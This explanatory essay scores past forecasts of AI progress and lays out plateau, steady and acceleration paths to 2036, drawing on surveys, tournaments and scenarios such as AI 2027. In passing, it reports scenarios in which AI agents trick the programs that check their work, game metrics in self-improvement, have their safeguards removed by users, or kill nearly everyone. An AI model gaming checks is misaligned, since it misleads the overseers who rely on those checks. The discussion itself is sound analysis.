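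The last question depends on whether innovations multiply faster than bottlenecks, the obstacles that new ideas have to overcome. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates. If both grow at the same rate, progress stays steady. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and progress accelerates. Kapoor and Narayanan read the history of electricity as evidence that bottlenecks are hard to overcome. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help overcome them faster than new ones appear.

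Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the growth of technology. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had generalized the growth of coal output into a law of progress, predicted that technological change would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of Ray Kurzweil's exponential curves, preferred S-shaped curves that level off. He expected internet use to settle at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

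As Fisher and Severini say, technical knowledge can't settle the matter, since an AI engineer has no special insight into how hospitals reorganise. But they go too far when they say that the answers are not open to scientific proof. A machine's economic effect depends on what it can do, whether or not it is truly intelligent, and researchers can measure how long bottlenecks last. If AI is removing bottlenecks, each industry should move from a working product to widespread use faster than the last. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, any industry where mistakes have serious consequences and knowledge is unwritten should take years to adapt, even after other industries have adapted.

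## How experts, forecasters and scenario writers have scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares forecasts, including his own, with the events of the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

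### How to score a probability

Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027. It happened in September 2026. The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

score = (p − o)^2

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Todd's 7% forecast scored (0.07 − 1)^2, or about 0.86. He would have done better by forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens.

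The rule gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If someone believes the chance of an event is q but reports p, their expected score is q(1 − p)^2 + (1 − q)p^2, which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

A good forecaster can get a bad score on a single forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 7% to each of a hundred events and seven of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the probabilities imply. The forecasts for the seven events that happened score 0.86 each, but the average over all hundred is an excellent 0.065. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts, and people who predict when human-level AI will arrive usually make only one.

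### Predictions from before 2012

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them decades old. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found expert forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by staff.

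This result is weaker than it sounds because it shows only that experts named much the same dates as everyone else. Many of those dates had not yet passed, so the experts could still have been right. Few of the predictions included probabilities, which rules out a Brier score. The sample also included only people who had chosen to publish a date, who may have been unusually confident or keen on attention.

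### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, avoids the last problem by writing to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences. It has done this four times. For each of the first three surveys, the table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each outcome.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
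|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The fourth survey, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The survey's response rate was 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites research suggesting that about 10% is normal for a survey sent to over 20,000 people. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents were paid, which made people with strong opinions less likely to be over-represented. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

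Survey respondents' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next survey, little more than a year later. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Compute had been growing steadily throughout, so many respondents seem to have reacted to a product they could try rather than to the trend behind it.

The wording of the question affected forecasts more than ChatGPT did. In every survey, the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and for the automation of all occupations were more than 60 years apart, although the two targets are nearly identical. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area had moved toward human-level performance while they had worked in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years until the area reached human level, compared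 with 24 years from the direct question about high-level machine intelligence and 93 from the question about all occupations.

The answers are also inconsistent in other ways. Between 2016 and 2023, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier, but the dates for 15 of the 18 individual tasks in both surveys moved later. Respondents apparently didn't base their date for high-level machine intelligence on their dates for the tasks it would have to do.

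### Milestones that have come due

The forecasts for individual tasks are the best test of the surveys, because AI has now done some of those tasks. Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, which in the later surveys meant that a leading lab could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

| Milestone | Survey | Year given a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Robots folded laundry in unfamiliar homes in late 2025, more slowly than people |
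| Write a high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Chatbots wrote passable ones by early 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | About 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 |
| Solve a major open mathematics problem | 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Researchers predicted dates that were too late for writing and mathematics and too early for laundry, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. They were still underestimating chatbots a few months before ChatGPT was released. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that experts thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering easily searchable questions better than an expert.

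The mathematics forecast was the worst. Its median was 30 years, which can be converted into a probability for a shorter period by assuming that the chance of a solution is the same every year. The chance of a solution within two years is then 1 − 2^(−2/30), or about 4.5%, and the penalty for that forecast is 0.91. The real distributions had other shapes, and some respondents gave much earlier dates, so this is only a rough guide to how surprised the typical respondent should have been.

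### Superforecasters and specialists

AI researchers know their field but have little practice at forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but know less about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and specialists together in a tournament about long-term risks, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, with 169 participants and 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its follow-up report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall.

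Specialists were more accurate than superforecasters about AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and specialists 24.6%, according to the Longterm Wiki. Forecasts at those levels get Brier scores of 0.82 and 0.57, where lower is better. Since the groups tied overall, superforecasters must have done better on some of the other subjects. This is probably because they start from how often things have changed in the past and expect big changes to be rare, which works well for wars and elections but poorly for a quantity that doubles every few months.

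One of the AI questions was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Yudkowsky and another AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, had also put odds on this during a 2021 debate about whether AI would improve gradually, as Christiano thought, or in sudden jumps. They chose a gold medal by 2025 because they disagreed about how likely it was. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

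| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Specialists in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | 0.71 or less |

Everyone in the table thought gold was unlikely, and everyone would have scored better by saying 50%. Yudkowsky scored best, but the result is only modest evidence for his view. An observer who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now favour Yudkowsky two to one, because he gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one.

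The institute has since set up a standing panel that makes new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize each. This happened within a year of the report's publication. The question was easier than the one in the 2024 survey, because substantial help to a human mathematician would have counted, but the panel's answer was also much closer to what happened.

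### Benchmarks, time horizons and revenue

Forecasts for a fixed date a year or two away give a clearer picture, and two groups made many of them. The first was the 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025 by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes most of them as early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The second was the institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

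| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld score, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) score, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
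| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most of the panel | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

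The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that they multiply a recent month's revenue by 12 or make a similar adjustment.

The AI Digest group's forecasts were close on most benchmarks. Todd's were far too low, although he was more optimistic than most of the panel. His FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the AI Digest group's correct forecast for the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for these errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure the faster pace would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed low scores would rise in a straight line, when small early gains should have led him to expect large ones soon.

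Almost everyone underestimated revenue. Many people in the AI Digest survey assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, though even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of only $19 billion.

The group did worse on questions about danger. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' risk, with median probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of about 0.26, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

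Forecasters underestimated the pace of change on some questions, but not all. The AI Digest group expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

### The scenario in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than has occurred. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company. The company's AI agents are clumsy in 2025 but useful for coding by 2026. In March 2027 it has an AI that programs better than any person, and by the end of that year AIs doing AI research have produced superintelligence. In one of the story's two endings, the company keeps racing against China and the AI kills nearly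 everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored the scenario's first year by comparing how long each change took with how long the scenario had predicted. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published. The scenario had leading companies reaching $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so its valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace.

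Across all the measured quantities, progress ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell well short, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% figure by averaging within categories first, but a simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%. Progress on time horizons matched the trajectory they say their model implied, but ran at only 66% of the pace of the one they published, which contained an error.

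In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence between January 2027 and the end of that year, or 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, so the rise would run from about December 2027 to mid-2029. Later data raised the estimated pace to about 75% in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. By November they thought that AI's contribution to AI research, which matters most in the scenario, had moved ahead of what the scenario projected.

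The scenario's writers had not expected events to keep up with it. They considered 2027 the single most likely year but put more than half of the probability on later years, so they should have expected a pace somewhat below 100%. The scenario also did better than most of its critics would have guessed. It underestimated the top company's yearly revenue in September 2026, predicting $38 billion when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

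Scenario writers have moved their own dates a good deal. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved it to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and by August it had moved to November 2027. Revising a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but a median that moves about two years in eight months is too unstable for plans that depend on the exact year.

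### Company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb is that when AI company leaders promise something in six months, it will arrive in six to 18 months. Some of their predictions fit this well. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was true of some teams at Anthropic but far from true of the software industry. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs.

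Others did worse. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any person by about the end of 2025, but this did not happen. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) contrasts this with an August 2026 report that Meta had abandoned a plan to rebuild itself around AI, which included cutting some teams by 60%. Altman's forecast can't strictly be wrong, because he said only that it "may" happen.

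Anthropic's most important prediction is nearly due. In March 2025 it told the US government that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", by which it meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields. AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics, but not in most fields. Models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and they would need to improve very quickly for the prediction to come true.

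These leaders need to attract money and staff, which gives them a reason to predict early dates, but their recent errors have been smaller than those of forecasters without that motive. However, nobody has systematically scored all of their predictions, and Todd's rule covers only a period in which AI improved unusually fast.

### Two sceptics and their lists

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025. He correctly predicted that there would be no AGI that year, that hallucinations would continue, that companies would praise agents but be unable to rely on them, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. But most of these predictions were that something would not happen within twelve months. Such predictions usually come true, so a forecaster who gave each a 95% chance would score well without knowing much about AI.

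Marcus did badly when he dismissed a specific advance. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Marcus's late-2024 bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, is a better test. They listed ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus pays $2,000, and otherwise Brundage pays $20,000. The bet was therefore worth taking for Brundage only if he was at least 91% confident of winning. One task is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which AI now does well. Another is to learn a new video game within hours, and recent models have done this with the simple games in ARC-AGI-3. But the list also includes Pulitzer-quality books and Oscar-quality screenplays, so Brundage could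 easily lose even if AI keeps improving quickly.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a longer record. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about robots, AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and he has graded them every January since. He often predicted that something would not happen before a given year. For example, he expected no widely available robot hands as dexterous as a person's before 2030, and so far that looks right.

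Brooks also predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area. On an ordinary reading, Waymo proved this wrong years before that date. Brooks has stressed how much such services rely on remote human help, which his original wording did not mention.

The score for his prediction about AI itself depends heavily on the grader. He expected that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning. He later counted large language models as fulfilling the prediction, but they are deep learning networks, so a stricter grader would mark it as still open.

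### What a track record leaves out

Scores depend on which forecasts can already be checked, and an early review makes forecasters seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 50% chance of happening by 2030. About five should happen. By 2026, perhaps two have happened and the other eight are still open. Someone who scores only the settled questions will find that both events happened, even though the forecaster gave each a 50% chance.

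This problem affects much of the evidence that people underestimated AI, including the 2054 date for mathematics and the panel's forecast for 2040. It doesn't affect forecasts for a date that has passed, such as the AI Digest benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025. Those were roughly right on average, although the same group's revenue forecasts were far too low. The tendency to underestimate AI is probably real but smaller than a list of the most striking misses suggests.

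The questions that people can check also tend to be about the fields where AI improves fastest. A question about a benchmark with automatic scoring has a clear answer within a year, while a question about whether AI can manage a hospital does not. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who forecasts benchmark scores well may still forecast human-level AI poorly.

Asking more people helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If each person's error has the same variance, and the errors of any two people have correlation r, the variance of the average of n people is the individual variance multiplied by

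r + (1 − r)/n

If 339 forecasters made independent errors, averaging their forecasts would cut the typical error by about 95%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would cut it by only 29%, and adding thousands more people would barely help. Forecasters' errors probably are correlated, because they read the same papers and watch the same charts, and none of the groups foresaw how fast AI would improve at mathematics. A hundred AI questions may likewise amount to only a few independent tests, since one burst of progress settles many of them in the same direction.

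Vague wording and changing definitions make other forecasts hard or impossible to score. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, so nobody could score the AI Digest question about it. Even careful organisers can describe a result unclearly. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of its panel, reported a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. A reader objected that this misdescribed the question, which had asked which of three scenarios would best match reality. A panellist could choose "rapid" as the closest match without expecting the novels or the cures.

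Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of chip density became a target for the whole industry, because each company expected its rivals to keep up with it. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent in a similar way, which may help them come true. A warning can have the opposite effect. *AI 2027* was written by people who want governments and companies to slow down, and Lifland and colleagues state that their dates apply only if developers go as fast as is technically feasible. If developers slow down in response, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

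## Plateau, steady growth or acceleration by 2036

Forecasts for 2036 differ mostly in their assumptions about how fast compute will grow and algorithms will improve, how much new data will add, how far skills will carry over between tasks, and how much AI will speed up AI research. Planners usually turn combinations of these assumptions into scenarios. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) has four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios under three rates of progress.

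Three paths cover most of the disagreement. The values in the table are rough illustrations, chosen to fit the evidence and forecasts of late 2026.

| Part of the forecast | Plateau | Steady growth | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.5-fold a year or less from about 2028 | 2.5-fold a year to 2030, then 1.5- to 2-fold | As in steady growth |
| New data | Helps only where a program can check answers | Helps one field after another, at a cost | AI produces better data and needs less of it |
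| Algorithms | Under 1.5-fold a year | Threefold a year to 2030, then slower | Tenfold a year or more |
| Transfer between skills | Weak | Partial | Strong, because AI finds better ways to learn |
| Research feedback | Fades | Helps, but can't sustain itself | Sustains itself for years |

Other combinations are possible. Strong feedback with very few new chips, for example, might produce a burst of progress and then a plateau.

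### Limits on growth around 2030

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd argued that AI companies can't keep increasing their inputs at present rates much past 2030. His updated version of October 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, discusses four limits:

- Money: companies are building data centres that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars.
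- Chips: AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones. After one more doubling, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. These need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind.
- Electricity: at current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase would take 40%.
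- Researchers: OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate it would need nearly a million by 2035.

Todd thinks that even with ASML working at full capacity, chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, compute will grow by a factor of about 1.56 a year (1.2 × 1.3), down from the recent three to five.

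Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year and algorithms have been improving threefold. Effective compute then grows by 2.2 orders of magnitude in two years. If growth in compute drops to 1.5-fold a year, the same gain takes 3.3 years. If algorithmic progress also slows to 1.5-fold, for lack of experiments and researchers, the gain takes 6.1 years.

The effect on a forecast depends on how much remains to be done in 2030. Suppose that at the start of 2027 some goal requires six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is growing by about one order a year. Developers would reach the goal at the start of 2033. Now suppose growth halves in 2030, to half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year. Developers cover three orders by 2030 and need six years for the other three, so the date moves to 2036. In general, a date T after 2030 becomes

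2030 + 2(T − 2030)

A forecast of 2029 doesn't change, while 2035 becomes 2040 and 2040 becomes 2050.

The requirement is therefore more likely to be met in any given year before 2030 than in any later year. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude, each order that developers cross has a 10% chance of being enough. At one order a year, the chance is 10% a year. Once growth in compute and algorithmic progress have both slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the chance falls to about 3.5% a year. Todd similarly concludes that either AI will become good enough to overcome these limits by about 2028 to 2032 or progress will slow.

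### The limits in 2026 data

The financial limit looks further away than it did in March 2025. Annual revenue from the leading AI models was a little over $10 billion then and had reached about $100 billion by October 2026. According to Todd, revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. At the latest rate it would reach $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of the world's output, in about 2.7 years. Growth that fast rarely lasts, but companies are spending as though much of it will continue. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) expects total capital spending on AI to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade. The podcast episode also considers whether so much borrowing could raise interest rates and bankrupt some countries, which would bring on the financial limit suddenly.

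Chips have become scarce sooner than Todd's date of 2029 suggests. Mehammer (2026) reports in *KI-boomen skaper kapasitetsproblemer* that ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 even after a planned expansion. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow toward the same rate.

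However, raw compute understates what the new chips can do. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while compute grew 2.6-fold. Even this may not be enough to meet demand for tokens, which appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?*.

Electricity is harder to judge. Four percent of US electricity averages about 20 gigawatts, so 40% would be about 200 gigawatts, the output of some 200 large nuclear reactors. Todd points out that electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price. Higher prices would attract builders of power plants, but getting permits and skilled workers would still take time. The 2026 figures support Todd's claim that growth in compute will slow, and suggest that chips will be the first cause.

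### The plateau path

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios. They differ in whether automated AI research brings rapid or gradual gains, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. In the Plateau scenario, developers run out of good text, and synthetic data proves expensive and ineffective. Each field needs its own checking program, and AI agents learn to trick these programs instead of mastering the work. A trade war and a weak economy then scare off investors.

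In the scenario, the leading company bets on one last training run in early 2027, using five times the compute of any public model. There are two endings. In one, the run brings only modest gains and AI share prices collapse, but cheap models keep spreading and AI is an ordinary tool by 2029. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. Users remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

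Events have already departed from the scenario, in which progress levelled off by late 2026 even though the largest models had used well over 10^27 FLOP. The largest known run by the middle of that year was about half that size, yet AI was soon solving famous problems in mathematics. The think tank, CFG, never forecast the plateau, and its *Beyond the AI Hype* judged that the rapid advance in capabilities "appears sustainable".

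A plateau could still begin later. The strongest case against AGI by 2030, in Todd's view, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes superhuman at tasks with answers that a program can check, but remains poor at long, ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context.
2. Companies automate the checkable tasks, and after that a better model earns them little more.
3. Free models catch up with the leading ones, and profits shrink.
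4. Investors stop paying for larger training runs, and progress slows.

On this path, AI in 2028 would solve most well-defined problems in mathematics and programming but still couldn't run a shop reliably. By 2031 models with similar abilities might run on a laptop. By 2036 many organisations would have rebuilt their work around AI, with people setting the goals and checking the results. The economic effect could still be large, because companies in 2026 had barely begun to use the models they had.

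Few prominent forecasters think a plateau is the most likely outcome. Todd gives a 30% chance to all outcomes other than transformative AI by 2036, including a plateau. A plateau would require skills to carry over poorly from one kind of task to another, and training with AI graders to fail on work that can't be readily checked. So far, Todd sees AI improving quickly at messier tasks too, though from a lower level.

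### The steady path

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on November 27 for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040.

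They disagreed mainly about a software-only singularity, which is self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data from the real world. It would continue through many orders of magnitude before fading, and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil considers this possible but thinks the evidence is too weak to make it likely.

Erdil's forecast also implies a higher yearly chance of full automation in the next few years than later, if an explosion would bring full automation with it. A 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 is about 10% a year, while going from 20% to 50% by 2040 takes only about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of full automation by the end of 2036 is about 40%, so even Erdil, who represents the steady path here, is far from sure of that path.

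In 2025, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth. Erdil has since moved to a much earlier date, a median of 2040, although this forecast is for full automation rather than economic growth.

Extending METR's trend gives rough dates for this path. In September 2026 the leading models had an 80% time horizon of about three hours. If that horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a working month in August 2028. Naam's company data suggested that AI was about five doublings further behind on real work, so it would be able to do month-long projects in ordinary software jobs by about April 2030. By 2031 AI might therefore do much of today's remote work, with someone checking it. By 2036 that work might need little checking, while care work, building trades and heavily regulated jobs would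 have changed less.

For growth to stay steady, companies have to keep finding useful data in one field after another and earn enough revenue to pay for it. AI also has to help its developers enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, but not so much that progress accelerates out of control. The slower growth of chips widens the range between these two limits by holding back a feedback loop that might otherwise speed up progress.

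### The acceleration path

Patel used to be a well-known doubter of short timelines. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term". Developers were paying to train models in separate skills, such as browsing the web or building financial models in Excel. He thought this made little sense if they were close to a system that could learn as people do.

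On November 13, 2026, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, announced a change of mind. AI as good as the best human AI researchers was now at most a couple of years away, and possibly a few months. AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030. Patel's argument has three main steps:

1. AI went from failing at high-school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, because mathematics has answers that a machine can check.
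2. AI research is similar. A developer can measure whether a change makes training more efficient, and doesn't need a theory of why it works.
3. Progress in AI research improves AI at everything else, because a better way of learning applies to many subjects.

Toby Ord objects to relying on mathematics because he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where trying thousands of plausible ideas would be very valuable. As an example, Patel cites an AI researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

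A reader also objected that someone has to define a measure before AI can improve on it, and that AI can learn to game a bad one. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests measures that are hard to game, such as the loss on text kept out of training, or how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. These are good measures for pretraining and learning speed, but the answer is weaker for judgement in a job, which has no agreed measure. A small experiment also may not show which method works best at large scale.

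Patel expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so progress would have to be six times as fast. If compute kept growing at its old rate of 3.6-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 12 times as fast as before. On Cotra's assumption that labor and experiments matter equally, this would take about 12^2, or 140, times as much research labor, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A company might supply that labor by running copies of an AI researcher, but the copies would need chips that the company also wants for experiments.

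Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as a year earlier, as well as usage figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers each used about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August. At Anthropic, the share of AI research work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to over 26% in August. Both figures measure how much the companies use AI, which can rise much faster than the value of the results.

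Narayanan objects to Anthropic's chart on the grounds that delegating a task isn't the same as automating it, and that automating many tasks need not speed up the whole process. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software moderately faster but still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. People may similarly remain a bottleneck in research because nobody can specify the work they do between tasks. METR's evidence of faster progress partly answers this objection because it covers results as well as AI use, but it comes mostly from well-specified tasks.

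If Patel is right, AI could be doing nearly all AI research by 2028. By 2031 it would surpass the best experts at intellectual work and be designing robots, factories and experiments. Forecasts for 2036 have little evidence to draw on, because they depend on how fast such AI could build things. Chip production may respond slowly, since ASML expects AI's effect on chipmaking to take 10 to 15 years, according to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold*. Superhuman AI engineers might shorten this, but they would still have to build and test machines.

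Besides Patel and Kokotajlo, Todd leans slightly toward this path. He puts the chance of transformative AI within the next few years at 40%, but warns that his figures can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

### Deliberate slowdowns and regulation

Most models that forecast dates don't include the possibility that people choose to slow down. Todd's percentages exclude a major pause, and Kokotajlo assumes in his warnings that nobody substantially slows the AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, also assuming no slowdown, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

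Such a figure differs from a plain prediction. If an outcome has a 40% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that prevents it, its overall chance is 0.75 × 40%, or 30%. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters estimate how dates would change under different policies, which would also help governments judge what their choices could achieve.

The effect of a slowdown depends on what it restricts. Christiano wants developers to pause progress in leading algorithms until security and alignment (making AI act as people intend) are ready. If they did this for a year while chip makers carried on, compute would still grow 3.6-fold, but algorithms would miss their usual threefold improvement. That would remove 0.48 of the 1.03 orders of magnitude of progress expected that year, a delay of about five and a half months. If AI's work on algorithms were driving nearly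 all the progress, the delay would be close to a full year. A cap on compute could also slow progress in algorithms.

Narayanan would directly regulate research in which AI develops its own successor without human involvement. He considers this more feasible than limiting compute. Such a rule would hardly affect steady growth and could prevent the fastest acceleration, but inspectors would need access to companies that keep much of their research secret. The rule would also need to cover rival countries. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary.

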